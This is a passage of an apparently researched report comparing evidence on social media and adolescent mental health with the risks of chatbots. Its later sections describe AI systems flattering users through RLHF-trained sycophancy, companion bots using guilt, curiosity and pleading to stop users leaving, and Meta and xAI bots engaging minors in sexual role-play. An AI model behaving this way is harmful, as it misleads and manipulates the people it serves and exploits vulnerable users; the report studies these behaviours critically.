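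Much of the remaining gap comes from what each team measured. Orben's headline figure covers television, games and owning a computer, and her measures of well-being range from happiness with schoolwork to self-hatred. In the British cohort, social media use alone accounted for a median of 0.9 percent of the variation in well-being. Haidt and Rausch call combining such different measures "blending", and they find it in other research too. Jeffrey Hancock and colleagues reviewed 226 studies and found almost no correlation between social media use and overall well-being (0.01), but a correlation of 0.13 with depression and 0.18 with anxiety.

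The choice of control variables matters even more. When Orben adjusted for family and personal circumstances, the median association between technology and well-being in the British cohort fell from −0.068 to −0.005. In *Screens, Teens, and Psychological Well-Being*, Twenge, Blake and colleagues (2020) objected to similar adjustments in another paper by Orben and Przybylski, which controlled for variables including closeness to parents and parents' distress. If heavy use causes arguments at home that make a girl depressed, adjusting for her relationship with her parents removes part of the harm the study is trying to measure. But an unhappy home might also drive a girl online and make her depressed, in which case failing to adjust would exaggerate the harm. A single survey cannot show whether heavy use causes the family problems or results from them.

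Twenge and colleagues also objected to fitting a straight line to the data, because light users of digital media often do better than both heavy users and nonusers. A straight line through such a pattern can be nearly flat. In an Irish survey, 12.0 percent of heavy weekday screen users had adjustment problems, compared with 6.4 percent of light users.

Later studies still find that social media use explains a small share of the variation in adolescents' symptoms. *Planned Social Media Ban and Depression and Anxiety in Adolescents* surveyed 365 adolescents with an average age of about 13 and found that measures such as the age at which they first used social media explained between 1 and 5 percent of the variation. Such figures do not show that the harm is small, and even a doubled risk could have a cause other than social media.

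### Which came first

Longitudinal studies follow the same people over time, so they can show whether heavy use tends to come before depression or after it. *Social Media Use and Depressive Symptoms During Early Adolescence* (Nagata, Otmar and colleagues, 2025) analysed data on 11,876 American children from the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) study, comparing each child with themselves at other ages. When a child's social media use rose, their depressive symptoms tended to be higher a year later, but higher symptoms did not precede a rise in use.

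This design controls for stable differences between children, such as temperament or a family's long-term poverty. It cannot control for events that change both a child's social media use and mental health. A boy who loses his friends after moving to a new school might spend more time online that year and become depressed the next, even if the time online did him no harm.

*The Effects of Social Media on Adolescent Mental Health* followed 1,195 young people in Melbourne with yearly surveys. Among those who used social media for over two hours a day, about 6 more in every 100 had high depressive symptoms a year later than among those who used it for less than an hour. The plausible range was roughly 3 to 10. The paper calls this a small increase in risk, but if the link is causal, there is one additional young person with high symptoms for every 16 who use social media that much. The estimated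 risks were greatest at ages 12 and 13. An earlier, large British study also found sensitive periods, at ages 11 to 13 for girls and 14 to 15 for boys.

The psychologist Candice Odgers argued in Nature that the longitudinal evidence points the other way, with young people who already have mental health problems using social media more, or differently. Haidt and Rausch reply that the three studies she cited do not show influence in that direction only, though they accept that some studies find influence in both directions. If depression leads a girl to scroll for longer and scrolling deepens her depression, social media is still harming her, but a comparison of heavy and light users would overstate its effect.

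Sleep is one likely route from social media use to depression, but probably not the only one. *Social networking site use, depressive and anxiety symptoms in adolescents*, a British cohort study, found that the association between use and symptoms remained after accounting for sleep.

In March 2026, Samantha Teague and colleagues published a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many others) of longitudinal research on children's use of digital media. Two researchers interpreted it differently in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to systematic review and meta-analysis on associations between digital media*. Christopher Ferguson, a psychologist at Stetson University, said screen time might predict barely 1 percent of mental health outcomes, and even this could be an artefact of weak methods. Orben, the lead author of the 2019 study that sceptics still cite, said most of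 the studies did not fully account for two-way influence and so could not prove causation. She also said the evidence strengthened the case that social media might cause harm, and she called clear action to protect young people "welcome and necessary".

### Experiments in giving up social media

Randomised trials avoid the problem of which way causation runs. The economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid American adults to deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. Their well-being rose by about 0.09 SD relative to people who kept their accounts. Before the 2020 election, Allcott and other academics worked with Meta on two larger trials, with about 35,000 users in total. Some users deactivated Facebook or Instagram for six weeks, and the comparison groups did so for one week. A combined measure of happiness, depression and anxiety improved by 0.06 SD for Facebook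 and 0.04 SD for Instagram.

People who were happier during a month without Facebook still demanded a significant sum to give it up for another month, according to *World Happiness Report 2026*, an annual study of life satisfaction around the world (Helliwell, Layard and colleagues, 2026).

Smaller trials have found larger effects. Haidt and Rausch rely mainly on a 2025 meta-analysis by Kaitlyn Burnell and colleagues, which pooled 32 trials with 5,544 participants. People who cut down on social media improved by 0.19 SD on depression, 0.28 SD on anxiety and 0.22 SD on well-being. Depression fell in 14 of the 16 trials that measured it clearly.

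These effects are two to seven times as large as those in Allcott's trials, perhaps because young people who use social media heavily gain more from a break than the average adult does. In one trial of 220 distressed people aged 17 to 25, depression and anxiety fell among the half who were asked to limit themselves to an hour a day for three weeks. But the 32 trials averaged only about 170 participants, and journals may be more willing to publish small trials with striking results. Participants also knew whether they had cut down, so their expectations could have made them report feeling better, as Meta said happened in Project Mercury.

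Ferguson pooled 27 experiments and found an average improvement of 0.088 SD, with a margin of error that included zero. Haidt and Rausch object that he mixed longer breaks from social media with breaks of a day or two, which can cause something like withdrawal. When other researchers split his data by length, breaks of less than a week worsened mental health by 0.175 SD and longer ones improved it by 0.156 SD. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers split the data after the results were known, which is the kind of freedom Orben's method was meant to control. A new trial comparing short and long breaks would be a fairer test.

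Haidt and Rausch estimate how an average shift of this size would change rates of depression. They use a well-being scale with a mean of 51 and an SD of 7, where a score below 41 suggests depression. If everyone improved by 0.22 SD, the share below 41 would fall from about 7.7 to 5.0 percent, a reduction of a third. If everyone improved by 0.06 SD, as in the large Facebook trial, the same calculation gives a reduction of about a tenth. Both figures assume that the whole population would respond as the volunteers did.

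The trials have a more serious gap for premise 2, because most participants were young adults or older. A two-week break at age 20 reveals little about how several years of use affect a girl who starts at 11.

### Facebook's arrival and the spread of broadband

Natural experiments can cover longer periods and whole communities. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin used existing surveys of students' health to study Facebook's staggered opening to colleges between 2004 and 2006. They compared the change in mental health at colleges that had just gained access with the change over the same period at colleges that had not. Facebook's arrival worsened an index of students' mental health by about 0.085 standard deviations, apparently because students compared themselves unfavorably with others.

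The result depends on the assumption that mental health would otherwise have followed the same course at both groups of colleges. This is open to question because Facebook launched at the most selective colleges first. Still, the study is some of the best causal evidence available, because it measures the effect on everyone at a college, including students who never joined. The effect may differ in size for 13-year-olds with smartphones.

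The broadband studies are closer to the right age and period. Haidt and Rausch cite studies finding that after high-speed internet arrived, self-reported mental health worsened in Germany, hospitals in Italy diagnosed more mental disorders, diagnoses rose among adolescents in Spain, especially girls, and suicide rates increased in the United States. In England, well-being fell most among adolescents who used social networks heavily.

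One American study found the opposite. Between 2000 and 2008, broadband was associated with fewer suicides and better mental health, which the study attributes mainly to jobs and economic growth. Haidt and Rausch treat this as an exception with an economic explanation. But broadband brings more than social media, so using the other studies as evidence about social media requires assuming that broadband's other effects are small. The English results help address this problem because they show the harm concentrated where social media use was heaviest.

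### Effects on a whole peer group

None of the individual trials can show what would happen if a whole social group quit together. If one girl leaves Instagram while her friends stay, she may miss invitations and jokes, which may partly cancel out any benefit from better sleep. If the whole class left, they might see more of one another. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found that American college students wanted an average of $59 to give up TikTok for a month and $47 to give up Instagram. When the researchers asked about a month in which most other students would also leave, the average price fell below zero, meaning that students would pay for it to happen.

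Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, explain why trials on individuals can miss such effects. Such trials are designed on the assumption that one participant's treatment does not affect another's outcome, but social media connects people. They cite an experiment in which Facebook showed users which of their friends had voted. It produced about 60,000 votes directly and another 280,000 through the users' friends, so counting only the direct effect would have missed most of the votes.

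A short break from social media also cannot measure harm that persists after people stop using it. A teenager whose confidence or friendships suffered over several years may not recover in two weeks. Short trials can even make a harmful habit look beneficial. Smokers who quit for two weeks are likely to become irritable and gain weight, though quitting is good for them.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues think these problems probably make trials underestimate the effects of social media, but they add that interactions between people can also dampen or reverse an effect. Their argument is a reason not to treat small results as evidence of safety, but it does not by itself show that large harms exist. A trial that assigned whole schools or year groups would come closer to showing whether they do.

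### What the critics dispute

In December 2023 a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the government, published a review that found existing studies did not show that social media was changing adolescents' health "at the population level". Defenders of the companies often cite this finding. The committee also concluded that social media can both harm and improve adolescents' health, which is compatible with premise 2.

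Seven months earlier, the US Surgeon General had found too little evidence to conclude that social media was sufficiently safe for children, and had called for urgent action. The two findings are compatible because one concerned proof of harm and the other proof of safety, and the evidence was too weak to establish either.

Bak-Coleman, Orben and colleagues criticise the committee for ruling out longitudinal studies as evidence of causation, because this implies that only formal experiments can establish it. Haidt and Rausch complain that the review emphasised Hancock's near-zero correlation with overall well-being, although his figures for anxiety and depression were much larger.

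*Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care* (Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski, 2026) compared the National Academies' review with reports by the Surgeon General and the American Psychological Association. Only four of the 617 scientific articles they cited appeared in all three sets of reports. Of the 355 articles mainly about social media, about 17 percent used a method that could plausibly support a causal claim, and 82 percent did not specify a platform. Some citations were wrong. For example, the American Psychological Association supported its claim that infinite scroll is particularly risky for the young by citing a study of self-control among Mexican-American teenagers that drew no conclusions about social media.

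Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski judged the National Academies' review the most careful of the three. Their chapter shows that official bodies overstated some of the research, and that much of the research could not have supported strong conclusions. It appears alongside Haidt and Rausch's chapter in the *World Happiness Report*, but does not test the seven lines of evidence.

Mansfield, Ghai and colleagues (2025), in *From Social Media to Artificial Intelligence*, examined how the 25 recent reviews that had attracted the most public attention dealt with the quality of the studies they covered. Eleven of the 12 systematic reviews among them assessed quality, but only four used those assessments in presenting their main findings. In two meta-analyses, the better studies found smaller or more consistent effects.

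They trace the problems to five failings.

1. Theory: single-cause explanations leave out influences, such as inequality or a pandemic, that affect both mental health and time online.
2. Measures: most studies ask young people to estimate their screen time, which they do badly. The total also does not distinguish a girl who is messaging her cousin from one who is watching videos about dieting.
3. Samples: studies rarely include minorities or adolescents in poorer countries, although social media may help some of them, including young gay and transgender people.
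4. Designs: most studies are correlational, and many researchers could have tried several analyses until one gave a significant result.
5. Policy: scientists and journalists present correlations as causes, and governments then legislate on that basis.

These faults are serious, but not all of them help the companies' case. Random errors in people's estimates of their screen time usually make a real association look weaker, so poor measurement can lead researchers to miss harm as well as to find harm that isn't there. Orben's 0.4 percent figure also relies on such estimates. Mansfield and colleagues have a stronger case when they say that the research cannot support precise claims, such as a safe number of hours a day.

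### Harm to some adolescents and harm to a generation

On the product-safety question, premise 2 is very probably true. Direct harms are enough to establish it, since some adolescents met their blackmailers and abusers through these products. The claim about depression is less certain, but the ABCD results, the trials and the evidence from Facebook's arrival at colleges all suggest a modest harmful effect, and they have different weaknesses. In the best trials, the average effect of taking a break is small, but there could still be large harm to some adolescents, particularly girls who start young, and real benefits for others.

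It is still unclear whether social media harmed adolescents as a population. Haidt and Rausch point out that between 2015 and 2018, life satisfaction among 15-year-olds fell significantly in 40 of the 47 countries and territories with data from PISA, an international survey of school pupils. Loneliness at school had risen in 34 of 35 countries since 2012. Both trends coincided with the spread of smartphones, but many other things also changed in those years.

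In a different survey, reported by Helliwell and colleagues, people under 25 now rate their lives higher than people that age did in 2006–2010, in absolute terms or relative to older adults, in eight of ten world regions. The exceptions are Western Europe and the group comprising the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Yet young people use social media to a similar extent almost everywhere. In the Middle East and North Africa they use it heavily, and their well-being has not fallen. The two surveys cover different ages and periods, so both could be right. But if social media alone had caused a sharp decline, it would be hard to explain why it was so regional.

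The association also varies by region. Western European girls who use social media for more than seven hours a day rate their lives almost a full point lower, out of ten, than girls who use it for less than an hour. The gap is about half as large for girls elsewhere, and close to zero for boys outside Western Europe. Helliwell and colleagues conclude that heavy use is an important part of the explanation for the decline in some countries. That is reasonable, but they also report that life satisfaction is much more strongly associated with a sense of belonging at school than with social media use.

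Some of this disagreement is about how much weight to give the cross-sectional studies. If the whole association in the Millennium Cohort were causal, heavy use would account for about a quarter of depression among 14-year-old girls, easily enough to show up in national statistics. If most of the association exists because unhappy girls go online more, heavy use could account for only a few percent. No study has yet measured the actual share for adolescents.

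### Errors that studies of AI could repeat

Counting hours of use would be the easiest mistake to repeat in research on AI. Mansfield and colleagues warn that self-reported time with AI could be an even worse measure than self-reported time on social media, because AI will be part of so many other products. An hour of help with algebra and an hour of confiding in a companion bot would count as the same exposure, so a study that averaged them could find no effect even if the confiding did real harm. Averaging different outcomes, such as loneliness and satisfaction at school, would cause the same problem.

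Researchers also lost the chance to observe many adolescents before they had social media, and they are losing the same chance with AI. Mansfield and colleagues cite a 2023 British survey in which four in five teenagers already used generative AI. Once nearly everyone uses a product, researchers have to study its effects by asking people to give it up. Withdrawal, participants' expectations and harm that persists after they stop can then distort the results.

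Researchers can also go wrong by concluding that a product is safe because its use explains little of the variation in mental health, or that it is harmful because heavy users are more often depressed. The second mistake will be especially easy to make with companion bots, because lonely people have an obvious reason to seek them out and may already be depressed. Researchers can guard against both mistakes by stating in advance which users they expect a product to harm, how much and how, and by measuring those users' mental health before they start using it.

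## How a chatbot differs from a social media feed

To predict which users a chatbot will harm, researchers need some idea of how it could harm them. In the first half of premise 5, that idea comes from social media. But much of what makes a feed harmful comes from the other people on it, and a conversation with a chatbot usually involves no other people.

| Mechanism | Social media feed | Chatbot |
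|---|---|---|
| Ranking for engagement | Central | Shared in part, since some companies tune replies for engagement |
| Comparison with peers | Strong | Absent |
| Harmful content and contact from other users | Strong | No strangers, but the chatbot can produce harmful content itself |
| Lost sleep and time | Strong | Shared, with less evidence |
| Cost of staying away | High if friends are there | Mostly absent |
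| Training on user approval | Affects which posts appear | Stronger, because it affects what the reply says |
| Human-like manner | Absent from the feed itself | Stronger |
| Memory of the user | Used to choose posts | Shared, and it also changes the reply |
| Constant availability | Shared, though friends sleep | Stronger |
| Long private conversations | Only with other people | Stronger |

### What the feed gets from other people

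Facebook likely affected college students' mental health by leading them to compare themselves unfavorably with their peers. A conversation with ChatGPT doesn't involve this comparison because it contains no classmates' holiday photos or like counts.

A conversation with a chatbot also involves no strangers. The unwanted sexual advances in Béjar's survey came from other account holders, and sextortion requires a criminal who wants something from the victim. But a chatbot can supply sexual content itself. Knox and colleagues report that Meta's internal rules explicitly allowed its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" interactions with children. They also describe a companion in xAI's Grok app that pushed sexually explicit role-play while the app's iPhone version was reportedly rated suitable for 12-year-olds. In these cases the company controls the source of the harm, which makes it easier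 to find and fix than the behavior of millions of strangers.

Leaving a chatbot also differs from leaving a social media feed. Many students would have paid for everyone to leave TikTok or Instagram together, which suggests that they stayed partly because their friends did. A girl who deletes a companion bot doesn't lose party invitations, but she may miss the bot. Undark's *AI Chatbots Need Guardrails to Protect Users’ Mental Health* (2025), an opinion piece by two researchers at the institute Data & Society, recalls that many users posted about loss and distress when OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. Because this attachment is between one person and one product, the person can end it without persuading classmates to leave too.

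The most obvious harms a chatbot could share with a social media feed are lost time and lost sleep. The two Data & Society researchers see people turning to chatbots during anxiety spikes and late-night loneliness. A chatbot will answer at 3 a.m., when a friend on Instagram is probably asleep. They don't estimate how many people lose sleep to chatbots, as Meta did for teenagers on Instagram.

### How training on approval produces sycophancy

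A feed's algorithm chooses among posts that other people have written, while a chatbot's developer shapes the reply itself, usually with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

1. People see two replies to the same message and choose the one they prefer.
2. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices by giving each reply a score.
3. The developer adjusts the chatbot so that it produces high-scoring replies more often, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

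*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows when this process makes a model agree more often with users' false beliefs. In the ideal case, step 3 multiplies the original probability of each reply by e^(β × score), where β represents how hard the developer optimises, and rescales the results to add up to 1. If replies that endorse a false belief tend to score higher than replies that correct it, even light optimisation makes endorsement more common.

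A small bias in people's preferences can greatly increase how often a chatbot endorses false beliefs. Suppose the original model endorses a user's false belief 30 percent of the time, and people prefer the endorsing reply in 55 of 100 comparisons. In the standard model of such choices, the endorsing reply then scores higher by the logarithm of 55/45, or about 0.2. If all endorsing replies score the same, and so do all correcting ones, endorsement rises from 30 percent to 34 percent at β = 1, 54 percent at β = 5 and 76 percent at β = 10.

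The result also depends on how often the original model endorsed the false belief. If it did so only 1 percent of the time, the same bias would raise that to about 7 percent at β = 10. A model that almost always names the capital of France correctly is therefore fairly safe from this process on that question. It is probably less safe when a user asks whether a friend treated them badly, because the model has only the user's account and could plausibly answer either way.

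Whether people prefer agreement is less certain. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a Meta study, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three datasets in which people chose between replies. In one, the preferred reply was more agreeable than the other 35.5 percent of the time and less agreeable 24.9 percent of the time. In another, the two figures were almost equal. The preference for agreement was often strongest where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user was right. The researchers conclude that the data weaken the simple story that people teach models to flatter them.

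That conclusion needs qualification. With ties split evenly, 35.5 against 24.9 is close to the 55–45 preference in the example, which was enough to more than double endorsement under strong optimisation. The relevant preference is the one raters show when the user is wrong, and this varied greatly. On mistaken moral and interpersonal claims, more agreeable replies led by 23 percentage points among voters on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, but trailed by 2 points in a collection designed to represent diverse values. A developer's choice of raters may therefore matter as much as the method. The Meta study did not train models on the human choices, so it cannot show how much these differences would affect a trained model's behaviour.

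Sycophancy can also arise when a model does the grading. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a model to write grading criteria for "supportiveness", and the criteria penalised replies that challenged the user's position. They trained a small model on criteria for 20 such values, and it wrongly agreed with users 39.9 percent of the time, compared with 36.9 percent for versions trained on the opposite values. The researchers had picked values likely to show the effect, and randomly chosen values raised agreement in some cases and lowered it in others.

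OpenAI's GPT-4o update suggests that the problem occurs in practice. In a passage quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, OpenAI said that its changes, including a new reward based on users' ratings, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

### What agreement does to the user

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. They also gave the models posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. When the forum had judged the writer to be wrong, the models still sided with the writer 51 percent of the time.

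In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a disapproving model. After eight rounds of messages, those who had talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves 25 percent more in the right than those who had talked to the disapproving one, and were 10 percent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the model more and were more inclined to use it again. Part of the difference may come from the disapproving model's criticism. The experiment measured intentions immediately after a single conversation, so it cannot show whether anyone's relationships were harmed.

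This is direct evidence of a harmful mechanism that is weaker on social media. Friends on Instagram may also side with a girl in a quarrel, but some of them know the other girl, and one may tell the first girl she was unkind.

### Manner, memory and long conversations

The human-like manner of chatbots matters less for this effect than many critics assume. In a separate experiment, Cheng and colleagues gave people replies that were either warm and informal or neutral and machine-like. The style made no significant difference to how strongly people believed they were in the right. In another experiment, telling people that a reply came from an AI made them trust it less but did not reduce its influence on their judgment. A label reminding users that they are talking to software may therefore do little to counter the influence of sycophancy.

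A chatbot's manner may still affect whether people can leave it. Knox and colleagues cite research on Replika users who felt guilt and shame about "abandoning" their companion by deleting or neglecting it. Users have no such relationship with a social media feed.

A social media feed uses information about its users to pick posts, while a chatbot's memory of a user can change the advice it gives. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models with about 3,300 messages designed to elicit wrongful agreement. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message raised the rate of wrongful agreement by an average of 7 percentage points, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different person made little difference, so the increase probably occurred because the profile matched the message. The users were invented, and real chatbot memories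 may be sparser or less accurate.

Long conversations create a further risk. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation grows. In the Meta study, length alone did not make models more agreeable. A long series of science, mathematics and coding questions slightly reduced wrongful agreement, while a personal conversation of similar length raised it by about 2 points, even when the conversation was somebody else's. These conversations were fixed in advance, so they could not reproduce a spiral in which the user and the chatbot keep building on each other's messages.

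Allan Brooks seems to have been caught in such a spiral. According to Undark, after long exchanges with a chatbot, he spent three weeks in May 2025 certain that he had discovered a new branch of mathematics. If he had posted the idea on a public forum, a stranger might have pointed out the mistake on the first day. Privacy protects chatbot users from ridicule and harassment, but it also keeps out people who could notice that something is wrong.

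### How companion bots respond to a goodbye

A companion bot that tries to stop people leaving is the closest counterpart to a feed ranked for engagement. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested six apps: PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.AI, Chai and Flourish. A language model played the user, exchanged four messages with the bot and then said goodbye. The researchers did this 200 times on each app and classified the 1,200 replies.

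On the first five apps, 37.4 percent of replies used guilt, curiosity or some other emotional pressure to delay the user's departure. The share ranged from 13.5 percent on Chai to 59 percent on PolyBuzz. Including Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, lowers the average to 31 percent. Flourish produced no such replies, which shows that a companion bot can let users leave without pressuring them to stay.

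The researchers then ran a randomised trial to test whether the tactics work. They had 1,161 American adults chat with a bot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The bot gave one of six replies, and participants could leave or stay.

| Bot's reply to the goodbye | Further messages | Further seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Wished them a calm and peaceful day | 0.23 | 16 |
| Said it existed solely for them and begged them to stay | 0.93 | 42 |
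| Said they were leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 |
| Protested that it had not had an answer | 1.46 | 55 |
| Described grabbing them by the arm | 1.59 | 63 |
| Said it had one more thing to say before they went | 3.60 | 98 |

Curiosity explained much of the effect of the last reply, and anger helped explain the extra messages after all five manipulative replies. People did not stay because they were enjoying themselves. In about three-quarters of the 250 continued conversations the researchers read, people repeated that they wanted to leave, many of them politely. A second trial found the same effect of curiosity whether people had chatted for five minutes or 15, so the tactic does not need a long relationship to work.

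De Freitas and colleagues infer that commercial apps exploit the moment when users say goodbye, but their audit cannot show that anyone designed the replies for this purpose. On three of the apps, the researchers talked to popular characters, whose creators may have written them to be clingy. A model trained on fiction could also respond like a jealous lover without being instructed to. The trial shows an effect lasting a minute or two, which is not evidence of lost sleep or depression. The audit also left out general assistants such as ChatGPT.

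Market pressure may remove the crudest tactics. In a final study, people who read the begging or arm-grabbing replies were much more inclined to stop using the app than those who read a neutral one. But the most effective reply, which aroused curiosity, did not make people more inclined to stop using it.

### Subscriptions, advertising and the cost of a reply

Social media companies sell their users' attention to advertisers, so an extra hour of scrolling usually brings in more money. Companion apps have a similar incentive. According to De Freitas and colleagues, PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai carried ads, and every app in their audit except Flourish sold premium extras. Knox and colleagues note that XiaoIce's developers explicitly optimised it for engagement.

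General assistants differ less from social media than they used to, now that ChatGPT carries ads. In January, OpenAI announced in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) that it would test ads on the free tier and on Go, its $8-a-month subscription. The ads launched in February. By late August they were earning money at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). More than 100,000 advertisers had used them by 21 October, up from 20,000 in late August, The Information reports in *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*.

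ChatGPT's ads depend on what people say to it. OpenAI uses a language model to interpret what a user wants over several turns of conversation and to select an ad, according to *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026). When a reporter asked the free version 500 questions for Wired's *I Asked ChatGPT 500 Questions*, about one in five questions that opened a new conversation triggered an ad. *ChatGPT is adding new ads* (Schoon, 2026) describes a format OpenAI began testing in October that shows ads while users wait for a response.

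OpenAI says that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers and that "we do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT". At launch, it did not show ads to users who said they were under 18 or whom it predicted to be, or in conversations about mental health. These are stronger commitments than Facebook made in its early years. But the promise about time spent does not cover how often people come back, and more questions create more chances to show an ad. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI’s New Business Model* asks how users could trust a model's answers if its developer trained it to produce advertising revenue. If that happened, excluding teenagers from the ads would not protect them, because they might still be talking to the same model.

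The incentive is modest so far. A billion dollars a year spread over more than a billion weekly users is less than a dollar per user, while a Go subscriber pays $96 a year.

Companies can also reply that very long conversations lose them money. Showing another post on a feed costs almost nothing, but a chatbot must compute every reply, and it has more text to process as the conversation grows. OpenAI lets free users turn off ads in exchange for fewer daily messages, which makes sense only if messages are costly to provide. A subscriber who pays a flat fee and talks for three hours every night may well be unprofitable.

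The cost of each message is a good argument against the idea that OpenAI wants everyone to chat for as long as possible, although ads offset some of that cost. The same argument is weaker against the charge that companies profit from dependence, because a company can limit messages and still gain from a user who could not bear to cancel a subscription. Sycophancy can also arise without any plan to keep people talking, because a developer who trains a model on users' approval may produce it by accident.

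### What these differences mean for research

Trials on individuals should reveal more about chatbots than they did about social media, because the effect of giving up a companion bot depends much less on what a girl's friends do than the effect of quitting social media does. Her peers will still have some influence, because a class in which most pupils confide in chatbots may offer less company to those who don't. A trial that assigned whole schools rather than individual pupils could check for this.

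Developers can also test many replies before release. De Freitas and colleagues exposed the farewell tactics using only a simulated user, a model that played the person. Facebook could not have simulated in 2004 what teenagers would post about one another ten years later. Developers can use a simulated user to find out whether a bot begs people to stay, but not whether a real person would be lonelier after a month of such replies.

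But each result applies more narrowly than it seems to. A test on a new account would have missed the 7-point rise in wrongful agreement seen when the model had a user profile. Because models differ so much, a good result for one is also weak evidence about its successor, which may be released within weeks or months.

### A homework assistant and a companion inside an app

A lonely pupil might use a general assistant for algebra and begin to tell it about a quarrel with her only close friend. She sees no peers to envy there and meets no strangers. She can't easily give the assistant up if her school expects her to use it, but that is different from staying on Instagram because her friends are there. The first half of premise 5 therefore gives little reason to worry about her.

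The second half is more worrying. The assistant may remember that she is lonely and feels badly treated, which could make it more likely to agree with her when she is wrong. If it tells her she did nothing wrong, she may be less willing to apologise and may lose the friend. Researchers have tested parts of this chain separately, with invented profiles and with adults whose average age was 38. Those studies don't show that the whole chain holds for a 14-year-old, but it is plausible enough to test.

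The comparison between chatbots and social media fits much better when the chatbot is a companion character inside a social media app. Undark notes that a chatbot's interface may look like personal messages from a friend, with a profile photo and checkmarks. In March 2025, Thongbue Wongbandue left his home in New Jersey to meet a woman in New York who was actually a character that Meta had made available on Facebook Messenger.

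Here both sets of mechanisms act on the user at once. A teenager who wants to avoid the character may still have to open the app to talk to her friends, and the company already knows how to increase the time she spends there. The first half of premise 5 is therefore strongest for this kind of product. This kind of product is also the easiest to study, because the company could hide the character from a random group of users and survey both groups about their sleep, mood and friendships some months later. The users who lost the character would keep their friends and their feed, so the trial would isolate the character's effect far better than Project Mercury could isolate Facebook's.

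## Emotional dependence on chatbots

Chatbots may cause harms of their own (the second half of premise 5), and critics most often name emotional dependence. A person is emotionally dependent on a chatbot if they rely on it for emotional needs so much that its absence distresses them or their other relationships suffer. Researchers don't always measure exactly this, which explains some of the apparent conflict between their results.

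### What counts as dependence

Frequent use of a chatbot is not enough to show emotional dependence. A translator may keep ChatGPT open all day and feel only annoyance when it goes down, which is practical reliance. The students in *Effects of Large Language Model–Based Offerings on the Well-Being of Students* said they didn't know what they would do without ChatGPT, but they were talking about emails, homework and looking things up.

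Attachment is a feeling of closeness and can be good for a person, as attachment to a friend usually is. Addiction is a stronger term than dependence because it implies compulsive use despite harm, often with craving and withdrawal symptoms. Many researchers borrow the vocabulary of addiction, but *Addicted, attached, or just delegating*, a review, notes that there is no official diagnosis of addiction to social chatbots.

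Suppose a woman kept at home by illness talks to a companion bot every day. She uses it to rehearse invitations she used to be too shy to make, so she now sees her friends more often. She is a frequent user and probably an attached one. Since her friendships are doing well, she is dependent only if she relies on the bot for comfort and would be distressed without it, which researchers can't tell from her usage log.

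If a man grieves when a company withdraws the model he has talked to for a year, his grief alone doesn't show whether he was dependent on it, because people also grieve for colleagues and pets they never depended on. He was dependent if he needed the model to meet an emotional need, for example if he could no longer calm himself at night without it. Even then, the dependence may not have been bad for him, since many people depend on a husband or wife in the same sense. It becomes worrying if he loses other relationships because of it. Another reason for worry is that a company can end his relationship with the model through a product update.

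### What the questionnaires measure

One common questionnaire, the Affective Dependence Scale, originally measured dependence on other people. Researchers have reworded it for chatbots. Users rate how strongly they agree that they always need chatbots to be available, or that they could not bear to lose access, though those who have never been without the chatbot can only guess at their answers.

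A newer scale, the LLM-D12, has 12 statements and scores practical and emotional reliance separately. One statement is that the chatbot makes the user feel less alone and reduces their need to talk to others. According to *Adaptation and Validation of the Turkish Version of the Large Language Model Dependency Scale* (2026), it measures how far the chatbot replaces other people, which is close to the definition used here. But users also score higher for "relationship dependency" if they agree that the chatbot makes socializing "more engaging and interesting", as worded in *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency Scale* (2026). The housebound woman would therefore seem more dependent because the chatbot had helped her friendships.

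Questionnaires can also miss people who consider themselves dependent. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (Milton, Ajmani et al., 2026) surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used general assistants at least weekly. Seventy-four agreed that they were dependent on chatbots, but their median response to being asked whether they were *emotionally* dependent was the strongest possible disagreement, the same as the other participants'.

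Milton and colleagues conclude that existing scales don't match young people's experience. But only five of the 74 participants used chatbots for companionship, and most described handing over schoolwork, writing or decisions. A scale of emotional dependence should give such people low scores. The scales may still miss milder emotional dependence. One participant felt a need to talk to a chatbot to feel better when anxious, and a person like that could honestly say that losing it would be bearable.

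The 74 typically opened a chatbot several times a day, while the others typically did so several times a week. Session length did not clearly differ between the two groups. A study that counted only long sessions could therefore miss someone who asks a chatbot for reassurance 20 times a day.

All these scales also depend on people noticing how a chatbot affects them. A man who has gradually stopped phoning his brother may not connect this with the chatbot, so researchers need to ask separately how much time he spends with other people.

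### Short-term relief from loneliness

There is good evidence that talking to a chatbot can make a lonely person feel better for a while, which is a real benefit for someone who has nobody to talk to that evening. In experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, talking to a chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as contact with another person. *CoMPASS* (2026) cites this result as evidence against the view that companion bots do only harm.

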